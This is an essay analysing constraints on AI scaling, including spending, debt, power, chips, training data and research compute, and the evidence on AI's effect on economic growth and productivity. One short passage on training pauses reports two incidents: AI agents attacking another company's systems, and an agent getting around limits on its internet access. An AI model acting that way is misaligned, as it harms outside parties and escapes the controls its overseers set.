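Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Capital spending is money for buildings, machines and other things that last for years. The four companies expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026, most of it on AI. (About a third of Amazon's spending in the third quarter was for businesses other than its cloud services.)

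A total of $725 billion would be 77 per cent more than the four companies spent in 2025. US output is about $31 trillion a year, or 43 times that total. If their spending kept growing by 77 per cent a year and US output grew by 5 per cent a year, including inflation, their spending would catch up with output in just over seven years. Four companies can't spend as much as the whole country produces, so their spending growth has to slow long before then.

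Investment in AI can outgrow the economy for a while by taking a larger share of it. After that, investment can grow quickly only if AI makes the economy grow quickly too. Cunningham and colleagues call this problem "running out of GDP", after a forthcoming paper by the economist Basil Halperin.

The table compares several slower rates, assuming chips keep providing 49 per cent more computing power per dollar each year, as Epoch AI estimated for 2023 to 2025.

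| What happens to capital spending | Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in computing power bought |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps growing at the 2026 rate | 77% | 2.6-fold |
| It reaches $1 trillion in 2027 | 38% | 2.1-fold |
| It reaches 9% of US output in 2032 | 31% | 2-fold |
| It stays within the companies' cash flow in 2027 | 11 to 25% | 1.7- to 1.9-fold |
| It grows only as fast as output | 5% | 1.6-fold |

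Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027, unless companies agree to serious "pacing" of AI. Talking Points Memo's *Yet More …* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the industry is counting on Americans to spend 9 per cent of output on AI in 2032, about as much as they spend on food. That figure is close to an upper limit for capital spending, which at that level would use up all of those sales and leave nothing for running costs.

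The cash-flow row comes from Bank of America's forecasts. The bank thinks the largest cloud companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their cash flow, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). That implies a 2027 cash flow of about $1 trillion. The bank expects the companies to spend $800 billion to $900 billion in 2026.

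The last row is close to what analysts expect from 2028. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, calculates that consensus forecasts put the cloud companies' capital spending at about 3 per cent of US output each year from 2027 to 2029, according to Asianet Newsable's *Apollo's Torsten Slok Says AI Capex Is Growing Nearly Twice As Fast*. On those forecasts, spending would jump in 2027 and then grow only as fast as the economy. But expectations have recently been too low. In January 2026 the four companies planned to spend about $640 billion that year, at least $80 billion less than they now expect.

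### Who pays when the cash runs out?

Five large technology companies are forecast to spend more on capital investment in 2026 than their operations bring in. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) compares the capital spending of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle with their operating cash flow. According to The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026), capital spending rose from 38 per cent of cash flow in 2020 to 69 per cent in 2025, and company forecasts imply 113 per cent in 2026.

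Investors have become less patient. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each spent more cash than they took in during the third quarter of 2026. The four big spenders lost $900 billion of market value the day after they reported, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion from investors, and Meta plans to raise $95 billion. The five companies in Van Nieuwerburgh's comparison issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year.

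Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, disputes that money is a serious limit and says "We can fund this plan". Some evidence supports him. Amazon's cloud sales grew by 39 per cent in a year, Google's more than doubled, and Google says customers want more computing than it can supply. If sales kept growing that fast, spending could grow with them for several more years.

AI companies now have to keep the confidence of lenders as well as customers. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, describes the risks to the financial system as moderate but argues that the boom can last only if AI companies meet high earnings expectations. Van Nieuwerburgh is more worried about hidden debt. Developers and investment funds increasingly build data centres with bank loans and private credit that outsiders know little about, then lease them to the large technology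 companies. A fall in demand could therefore hurt lenders who don't appear in those companies' accounts.

### Electricity, chips and the time it takes to build

Even a company with unlimited money has to wait for suppliers. Epoch AI's 2025 article *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long the wait becomes as a company invests more in computing.

| Investment in computing | What the company needs | Typical wait |
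|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Its own chips | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre and a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | about 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

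Each tenfold increase in investment adds roughly a year to the wait for results. These delays add up if investors want to see results before they pay for the next expansion. In 2025 OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of computing, and the amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Epoch AI expected longer waits to postpone this until about 2035, which implies growth of about 1.5-fold a year.

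Investors have been bolder than the article expected. The four big companies raised their spending plans during 2026, and Google had signed $924 billion of future purchase commitments by the end of September, long before it could know what those purchases would earn. But physical delays have started to appear. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late.

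Electricity may be the hardest of these limits to overcome. Powell (2026), in *Dutch Disease and the Emasculation Risks of American AI*, calls power generation and grid connections the most acute physical constraint. The world's AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year, while the computing power per watt of Nvidia's best chips has risen by roughly 50 per cent a year. AI's electricity use must therefore have more than doubled each year, and five more years at that pace would multiply it about fiftyfold. According to INET's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI*, JP Morgan Chase projects that companies will build 122 gigawatts of data-centre capacity between 2026 and 2030, equivalent to more than a hundred of today's largest sites.

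Companies can get round a slow grid connection by building their own power plants or reopening old ones, such as the nuclear plant at Three Mile Island. They can also build faster. Elon Musk's company xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, whereas a project of that size typically takes one to two years. Epoch AI concedes that waits may lengthen only half as fast as it assumed, but still expects them to slow growth.

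Chip factories will be harder to speed up. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) explains that AI had an unusual head start. Before ChatGPT, manufacturers already made close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, and they could quickly switch factories to AI chips. Once they have switched most of that capacity, further growth needs new factories. Epoch AI's rate of 3.3-fold a year implies that the world's AI computing power has grown roughly 200-fold since the start of 2022, far more than new factories alone could have supplied in that time. The essay claims a thousandfold increase, which seems too high.

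AI chips also need fast memory beside the processor, and only a few companies make this memory in large quantities. A shortage of it can delay AI chips even when there are enough processors. A shortage also makes spending a worse guide to growth. Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Shares 'Three Great Charts'* reports that the rating agency S&P gives rising component costs as one reason capital spending could reach $1 trillion in 2027. If components keep getting more expensive, a dollar will buy less than we assumed in the table of spending rates.

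### Can more AI researchers make up for scarce chips?

If computing power grows more slowly, AI companies might compensate by having AI do much more of the research. This would work only if extra thinking can replace experiments. A clever researcher may need fewer experiments to find a good idea, but someone still has to test it, and the test may need thousands of chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily computing and staff can replace each other at AI companies. They collected data on staff, pay and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, one per company and year. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which companies raise the ratio of computing to staff when pay rises by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing.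 A value above 1 means that companies can replace one with the other fairly easily, while a value below 1 means that each is of limited use without more of the other.

Two assumptions about computing gave opposite answers. The estimated elasticity was 2.58 assuming that research depends on the total amount of computing, but −0.10 assuming that it depends on the number of experiments close in size to the leading models. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

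The two answers differ because the price of computing fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. Judged by the falling price of computing, this suggests that they were using it to replace people. But leading models grew so fast that an experiment near their size became more expensive, even relative to researchers' rising pay. Since companies increased computing's share of their budgets even as these experiments became more expensive, they probably can't do without them.

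The difference matters greatly once AI can do the work of researchers. The table uses Whitfill and Wu's formula to show how much research effort would grow if computing stayed fixed and the number of equally good researchers, human or AI, increased. It gives computing and researchers equal weight, and uses 0.1 for the second case because the formula needs a positive number.

| Researchers | Elasticity of 2.58 | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 0.1 |
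|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 4.6 times the effort | 3.2 times | 1.08 times |
| 100 times as many | 35 times | 10 times | 1.08 times |

If the elasticity is 0.1, the first few extra researchers help a little and the rest hardly help at all, so software alone would be very unlikely to produce a self-sustaining acceleration.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had better data for the first, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of leading models shouldn't have changed the result, and doing so changed it completely. The second estimate fits the idea that the benefits of some methods show up only in large models. But Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run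 never changed. They concede that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

An elasticity near zero is also hard to reconcile with what has happened since. AI seems to have roughly doubled the speed at which Anthropic finds better algorithms, which would hardly be possible if extra research work were useless without extra experiments. But Anthropic's computing power was also growing, so this doesn't show what would happen if that growth stopped. Theory hasn't settled this either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, does not model shortages of computing for experiments.

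Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could directly test how much computing limits research by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. AI could ease the limit by getting better at predicting from small experiments what will work in large ones, though Whitfill and Wu assume that it doesn't.

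### Is AI running out of things to learn from?

Text from the web is limited, and larger models need more of it. *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that it will run out sooner than people used to think because many recent models are sparse, meaning they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token of text. Sparse models take less computing power to run, but they need much more text to make the best use of their training compute.

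An influential study found that about 20 training tokens per parameter was best, and Meta later reported 40 for its largest Llama 3 model. The post estimates that a model using one in 32 of its parameters at a time needs six times Meta's figure, or 240 tokens per parameter in use.

Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use, so these ratios determine how much text a training run needs. With 10²⁶ operations, roughly the scale of the largest models of 2025, a developer would need about 26 trillion tokens at the Llama ratio and 63 trillion at the sparse one. If training compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year, the text needed will roughly double every year, growing faster than the amount people write. The sparse model would then need about 285 trillion tokens two years later.

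Developers can train on the same text several times, but readers of the post disagree about how much that helps. One argues that web text is already repetitive. Ten thousand descriptions of different churches may teach a model little more than how to describe a church, so training on them again would add almost nothing. Another replies that the usual forecasts already account for this repetition because they are based on real text, and that new text still helps even when it is unoriginal.

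Better data may matter more than additional data. Algorithmic progress could fade once companies run out of ways to improve their training data, if most of that progress comes from better data, as the researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025. *Algorithmic progress in language models* concluded instead that most new methods help models learn more from the same data. In that case, models would learn more each year from a fixed supply of text.

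AI can produce some of the missing data. In programming and mathematics, one model can write a problem, another can try to solve it, and a computer can check the answer, so the supply of useful exercises is limited mainly by computing power. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could also help design the practice environments that developers use in later stages of training. But this depends on recognising a good result, so a shortage of data is more likely to slow progress in work that needs judgement than in work that a computer can check.

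### Limits that people choose

Some limits are political. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues, who take these figures from The Economist, put the value of projects cancelled over three years at $85 billion. That is less than an eighth of what four companies plan to spend in 2026 alone. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis counts 2,441 American projects due to start construction between 2026 and 2028, although he gives no source. So far, opposition has probably affected where companies build more than how much. Opposition could become more serious if disappointment with AI turned the wider public against the technology, a possibility that Axios lists alongside financial and environmental limits.

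AI companies have also paused some of their own training. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had stopped part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked another company's systems, and Anthropic paused some riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access. These pauses have not visibly slowed growth. OpenAI's researchers used far more AI agents in October than in September, and the company's internal capability index was still rising quickly in November.

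A short pause would slow growth only slightly. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a two-week pause leaves them about 9 per cent shorter than they would otherwise have been. A year-long pause would leave them about a tenth as long, but one company could hardly stop for that long while its competitors carried on, so a long pause would need an agreement or a law covering all the leading developers.

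### What would slower computing growth do to AI?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much a slowdown in computing would delay longer tasks. They assumed that a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, and that better algorithms come from experiments, which also need computing. A slowdown therefore affects AI twice, through smaller training runs and through fewer discoveries. From these assumptions, and from the steady growth of both computing and time horizons between 2019 and 2025, they derived a simple rule:

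growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of computing for research and training

Here c is a constant estimated from OpenAI's past. If the growth rate of computing halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon.

They then applied the rule to OpenAI's projections of its spending on computing, which imply slower growth from about 2028. Models would reach a 50 per cent time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80 per cent success rate, a one-month horizon would arrive seven years later than under the old trend. Harder milestones would be delayed longer because AI would have further to go after the slowdown begins.

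Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but share the same algorithms. Within a family, the time horizon rose steadily with training compute, by a factor of about 2.8 for each tenfold increase. The gains showed signs of shrinking at the largest sizes. When they allowed for this, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. Including human researchers made little difference, as halving the growth of computing then cut the growth of time horizons by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

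The dates in this forecast already look too late, because it used METR's old doubling time of seven months and the latest estimate is 3.6 months. The rule also looks less reliable, because the available figures don't show a matching acceleration in computing. Something else must have helped shorten the doubling time, perhaps new training methods or AI's own contribution to research.

The basic idea still applies to newer figures. The table starts from GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of a working week in September 2026 and shows what would happen if the growth rate halved immediately.

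| 50% time horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7.2 months | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | spring 2027 | end of 2027 | about 7 months |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | mid-2028 | early 2030 | about 20 months |

The size of the slowdown depends mainly on whether algorithmic progress slows too. The next table compares both cases, using the earlier estimate that the Epoch Capabilities Index rises about 15 points a year when efficiency triples and training compute grows 3.3-fold each year. Both cases assume that training compute grows in line with the computing power companies buy.

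| Yearly growth in capital spending | ECI points a year if algorithms keep their pace | ECI points a year if they slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 77% | 13 | 12 |
| 38% | 12 | 9 |
| 5% | 10 | 6 |

If spending grew only as fast as the economy, AI would therefore improve at between two-fifths and two-thirds of that 15-point rate. The lower figure is more realistic if experiments are as hard to replace as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate suggests.

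### A slower exponential, a pause or a halt

A slowdown, a pause and a permanent halt have very different long-term effects. Suppose that some measure of AI doubles every year, so that after ten years it is 1,024 times its starting level. If it doubles every two years instead, the multiple is 32. If growth stops for two years and then resumes at its old pace, the multiple is 256, though it can still reach 1,024 if developers catch up after the pause, which is possible if they kept accumulating chips and ideas during it. If growth stops permanently after three years, the measure stays at 8 times its starting level.

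Most of the limits on money and supply would probably slow exponential growth rather than stop it, because companies would still buy computing power and each new generation of chips would still be better. A financial crash could cause something closer to a pause in growth. Slok warns that spending, which is growing by about 0.85 percentage points of US output a year, could fall just as quickly if demand is lower than expected. That would take it from about 3.1 per cent of output in 2027 back to its 2025 level of 1.4 per cent in two years.

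Even a crash on that scale might not reduce the computing power that companies buy each year. Spending would fall by about 29 per cent a year, but if the computing power that a given sum buys kept rising by 49 per cent a year, companies would still buy about 5 per cent more each year. The stock of AI chips would keep growing, though much more slowly than now. But chip makers would have less money for research, so the 49 per cent rate probably wouldn't last.

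A recovery after a crash could be fast, but not as cheap as the one that followed the telecommunications boom. Optical fibres laid in the late 1990s were still useful years later. Google expects its servers and networking equipment, which took about 65 per cent of its technical spending in the third quarter of 2026, to last six years. The rest went on data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. After a long pause, companies would still have many of the buildings but would have to replace most of the chips.

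## Would faster AI progress make the economy grow faster?

Faster AI progress would probably make the economy grow faster, but by much less than AI improves. Most products also depend on work that AI can't do, and this work limits growth even when everything else becomes cheap. Economists mostly forecast between 0.1 and 3 percentage points of extra growth a year. Growth above 10 per cent would require AI to take over a large share of all work within a few years. American productivity has grown faster since 2022, but nobody has shown that AI is the main reason.

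### From a cheaper task to higher output

Capability does nothing for output until people use it. Anton Korinek, who leads Anthropic's research on the economics of advanced AI, makes this point in NPR's *A new Anthropic model* (2026). Once people do use AI, the first benefit is a saving, because the same work takes less time or money. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, estimate the saving for the whole economy by multiplying four numbers:

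productivity gain ≈ labour's share of income × m × d × a

Here m is the share of all tasks that AI can affect, d is the share of that work people do with AI, and a is the gain on each piece of work, as a natural logarithm. In the middle scenario for 2030, this gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 per cent. A gain of 0.45 means that people produce 57 per cent more for the same cost in the work they use AI for, but productivity across the whole economy rises by only about 3 per cent.

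Total output rises further, by 8.3 per cent, because automated work needs computers and other equipment, and investors build more of them. By 2030 the country has about 14 per cent more capital than it would without AI.

Larger savings usually come when firms reorganise their work around a new technology, as factories eventually did with electric motors. Korinek and colleagues don't model reorganisation separately, so its savings can only appear in their model as larger gains on each task.

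AI can also help people invent things, which could raise growth for longer. This effect is tiny in Korinek and colleagues' model. Even in the most extreme scenario, the stock of useful ideas is only 0.6 per cent larger by 2030, because research still needs physical work and new ideas take decades to build up. They think this estimate is probably too low, since the model leaves out some of the ways research could lead to further automation.

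### Why weak links hold back growth

A weak link is a necessary step that improves slowly and so limits the whole process. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because cold weather had stiffened a rubber seal called an O-ring. Making every other part of the shuttle twice as good would not have saved it.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They treat AI as the latest stage of two centuries of automation, after textile looms, steam engines and computers. As Jones (2025) summarises their argument, growth depends less on what people do well than on what is essential and hard to improve. When machines make one part of production very cheap, people spend most of their money on the other parts. But the three economists also found that growth could become explosive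 if AI automated everything, including research.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer can solve a huge set of equations almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which equations are worth solving. That decision is a weak link, a task that limits output however fast the other tasks become. US income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, even as electricity, antibiotics and the internet spread. Jones thinks AI could raise that rate, but expects large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

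Suppose that every product needs all tasks in fixed proportions, and that AI makes half of the tasks, measured by cost, free, while the other half cost as much as before. If everyone who did the free tasks moves to the remaining ones, the country can do twice as much of the remaining work, so output doubles but can't rise any further. A doubling spread over ten years adds about 7 per cent a year, and then the extra growth ends. If the displaced people can't do the remaining work, output doesn't rise at all.

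Real proportions aren't completely fixed, because people use more of whatever becomes cheap. How much more depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 when proportions are fixed. If a share s of all tasks becomes free, the standard model gives:

- output multiplied by (1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ)) if people and equipment stay where they are
- output multiplied by (1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ)) if they move to the remaining tasks

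| Share of tasks that become free | Elasticity | Output if nobody moves | Output if everybody moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| 50% | 0 | unchanged | 2 times |
| 50% | 0.2 | 1.19 times | 2.4 times |
| 50% | 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |

The first row is roughly Jones's own example of software, which makes up about 2 per cent of the US economy, so unlimited free software would make Americans only a few per cent richer. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports another of his calculations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, or half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by just 19 per cent. That matches the third row, so Jones seems to have assumed that the elasticity is 0.2 and that displaced workers produce nothing else. With the other assumptions unchanged,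 output would more than double if those workers all found other work.

Weak links therefore rule out infinite output from partial automation, but they don't show that the gain must be small. Its size depends on the elasticity and on where the displaced workers go.

### Could growth explode slowly?

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) measures how much automation contributed to past growth. A firm replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, because the machine improves faster than the worker would have. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at least five percentage points a year faster than people. After 20 years at that rate, a machine does the task for less than two-fifths of what a person would have cost.

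If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, total factor productivity would have hardly grown by 2023, even with continued improvements in machines. In a talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Jones and Tonetti attributed around half of past economic growth to automation.

They then used this history to simulate the future. In the simulation, growth speeds up for at least 75 years and eventually reaches 5 per cent a year or more. But output is only 4 per cent higher by 2040 than it would have been at a constant growth rate, and 19 per cent higher by 2060. That adds an average of 0.2 percentage points to annual growth over the first twenty years and 0.4 over forty. The results for those 75 years are similar whether machines eventually take over every task or leave a few to people.

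These numbers are provisional. Jones and Tonetti estimated how many tasks each industry had automated by asking ChatGPT, and they warn that better data could change the results. The simulation also assumes that automation will follow its past pattern, an assumption that people who expect explosive growth dispute. Coey complains in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that nothing in the model is specific to AI, so it is unlikely to change an optimist's mind.

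In a faster scenario from the same work, called "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen much earlier, and so expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) make a more general case that growth could become about ten times faster if AI can replace human labour broadly. A human workforce grows slowly however much the economy produces, but companies could quickly expand an AI workforce by building more chips. More workers would also produce more ideas, so doubling all the inputs could more than double output. Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections, including regulation and bottlenecks in production, and conclude that none of them decisively rules out such growth. This is a weaker claim than saying that such growth is likely.

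Explosive growth would require machines that can do all the work and are also much cheaper than today's capital for what they produce. If machines did all the work, growth would equal the share of output that people invest, multiplied by the output from each unit of capital, minus the share of capital that wears out each year. Korinek and colleagues put US capital at 3.5 years of output and its yearly wear at 5 per cent. If people invested a quarter of output and machines were no more productive than today's capital, the economy would grow by only 2.1 per cent a year (0.25 / 3.5 − 0.05). If each unit of capital produced four times as much, growth would be about 24 per cent a year.

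### What the forecasts assume

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, has one of the lowest estimates. He expects AI to raise US output by 1.1 to 1.6 per cent over ten years (MIT Technology Review, quoted in Greenspun 2025). He started from estimates of how many jobs AI affects and thinks its benefits will be limited to certain kinds of work. In the Kent Clark Center's survey of economists, *AI and growth*, he said that the uncertainty was huge and that substantial growth would need applications that did not exist yet. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of the figures he used and estimated that AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, compared with his estimate of less than 0.1.

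Forecasts from 2023 were higher. Goldman Sachs forecast an extra 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, and the economists Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek forecast an extra 2.8 (Cunningham 2025, *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*).

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public how fast the economy would grow. The median forecast in every group was 2.5 per cent a year, about half a point above the usual medium-term forecasts. Experts raised their forecast to around 4 per cent when told to assume rapid progress, with AI better than people at many mental and physical tasks.

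Ben Moll and Alex Imas expect huge advances in AI, but in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) they call economic growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They think 4 to 5 per cent is more reasonable.

| Forecast | Period | Growth | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 10 years | 0.1 to 0.2 points extra a year | AI improves a limited set of jobs |
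| Jones and Tonetti, main case | to 2040 | 0.2 points extra a year | Automation continues much as in the past |
| Karger and colleagues, rapid progress | to 2050 | about 4% a year | AI is better than people at many tasks |
| Moll and Imas | 10 to 15 years | 4 to 5% a year | AI improves fast but the economy changes slowly |
| Korinek and colleagues, three scenarios | year to January 2030 | 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% | See the next table |

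Moll and Imas suggest estimating how rich people will be in 15 years and then calculating the growth rate that implies. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 per cent a year, so even their "reasonable" figure would be remarkable. Growth of 16.6 per cent a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

They argue that double-digit growth needs five things to happen together:

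- AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the goods and services that it automates.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively.

The second condition is another form of the weak-link argument. If AI makes films and legal advice nearly free, people may spend the savings on houses in good locations or care from other people, and AI does less to expand the supply of these. The third condition also poses a serious difficulty. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, output in 2030 is 32 per cent higher than without AI, but labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent. Total pay is then almost the same as without AI, and the owners of capital receive nearly all the extra income. They would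 have to spend or invest it for growth to continue, and the model leaves out the damage weak demand could do.

The fifth condition may not be necessary, at least for a short burst of growth. In the extreme scenario, cheaper cognitive work and a large increase in capital are enough to make the economy grow by 15.4 per cent in a year, although AI hardly speeds up the discovery of new ideas outside AI itself. Automated research matters more for keeping growth that high.

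Moll and Imas have bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15 per cent in every year through 2033. They would lose if growth in any one of those years matched growth in the final year of the extreme scenario.

### How fast AI spreads matters most

The three scenarios differ in how much work AI can affect, how much people use it and how much it helps. Korinek and colleagues present them as illustrations and don't say how likely each one is.

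| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Gain in productivity where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work that it does without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Total factor productivity, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
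| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |

The productivity gain is about 20 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one because three differences in the table's assumptions multiply together. In the extreme scenario, AI affects 2.5 times as much work, people use it for three times the share of that work, and the gain on each task is 2.7 times as large when measured in logarithms. Replacing any one of these extreme values with its modest value cuts the productivity gain from about 14 per cent to between 5 and 6 per cent.

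Better AI can therefore raise output substantially only if people also use it widely and save a lot by doing so. In the middle scenario, expanding AI's reach from 30 to 50 per cent of tasks, with everything else unchanged, would raise the productivity gain from about 3 per cent to about 5 per cent. That improvement is worthwhile, but it would raise the level of output without permanently raising its growth rate.

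Much of the gap between double-digit growth and the lower forecasts comes from how many years the gains take to arrive. If the extreme scenario's 32 per cent gain in output arrived over 15 years instead of by 2030, it would add 1.9 points a year to ordinary growth of 2 per cent. The total of 3.9 per cent is just below the range that Moll and Imas consider reasonable. This isn't a forecast, because AI would presumably take on more work over a longer period.

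Other evidence also suggests that economic growth depends on the speed of adoption and on weak links rather than on the pace of AI research. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would exist.

A model by Epoch AI produces extremely fast growth partly because it lets automation spread quickly. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI has automated only 30 per cent of useful tasks, a result that surprised the model's builders. Korinek and colleagues get 15 per cent growth at a similar share. Models that reach that share within a few years produce explosive growth, whereas Jones and Tonetti's model, in which automation continues gradually, does not. The choice of elasticity also matters. Jones and Tonetti use a lower value than the 0.5 in the three scenarios,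 which makes their weak links harder to avoid.

### What productivity data show so far

US labour productivity growth has risen from 1.5 to about 2.2 per cent a year since the middle of 2022, but it remains well below the nearly 3 per cent of the 1995 to 2004 boom. In his August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson doubts that AI alone started the increase. He notes that AI investment was small at the time, and he also points to the recovery from the pandemic, when unusually many people changed jobs or started businesses. AI may have begun to contribute later, as investment and adoption grew.

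If AI were already raising productivity, industries that use it heavily should have improved most. Syverson measured how much each industry's contribution to productivity growth changed between 2007–19 and 2019–25, and compared that change with the share of firms in the industry that had adopted AI. Information, finance and professional services used AI most, while mining, construction, hotels and restaurants used it least. Industries that used more AI tended to improve more, but the relationship was too weak to rule out chance.

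The correlation is weak largely because of retail, where productivity accelerated sharply although few firms had adopted AI. Without retail, the correlation is more than twice as strong and much less likely to be due to chance. Syverson admits that dropping an awkward industry is "to live dangerously", and he is right to be wary, because with so few industries, choosing which to include after seeing the result can produce almost any answer.

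Some of the growth comes from building AI rather than using it. A new data centre counts as output even if nobody has yet done anything useful with it. Research from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, reported by Mint, found underlying productivity gains close to zero after removing the effect of such investment. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, estimated that data centres and related investment accounted for about 90 per cent of US growth in the first half of 2025, although his calculation did not subtract imported chips.

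Tighter immigration policy has also removed many workers from low-productivity industries, such as farming and construction, which raises average productivity even if no individual worker becomes more productive. Output has often outpaced employment before, growing at least two percentage points faster in nearly a third of years since 1950.

Mint roughly estimates that AI added 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth over the year to early 2026. In the American worker survey, the share of work hours that people thought AI had saved rose by a similar amount, about 0.34 points a year, between 2024 and 2026. That would account for about half of the 0.7-point rise in productivity growth since the 2010s. But this assumes that workers correctly judged how much time they saved and used all of it to produce something. Time saved since 2024 also can't explain why productivity had already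 started growing faster in 2022.

Most executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect of AI on productivity yet. They expected it to raise output by 0.8 per cent over three years, which is less than 0.3 percentage points a year and much closer to Acemoglu's estimate than to the middle scenario.

Speeding up one task can raise final output by much less. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liu Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise in proportion. If coding took 36 per cent of the work on a release, and AI made it 2.8 times as fast while everything else took as long as before, releases would rise by 30 per cent. Testing, design and deciding what to build could easily account for the other 64 per cent. The downloads suggest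 that demand is also a limit, since people don't have more time or need for apps just because companies can make more of them.

### Could the gains be hidden by a J-curve?

Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson have an explanation for why a powerful technology might at first seem to do little for productivity. Firms have to train workers and redesign their operations before they can use it well. This is an investment, but national statistics usually record only the cost. Measured productivity therefore follows a J-shaped curve, dipping below its true level at first and later rising above it.

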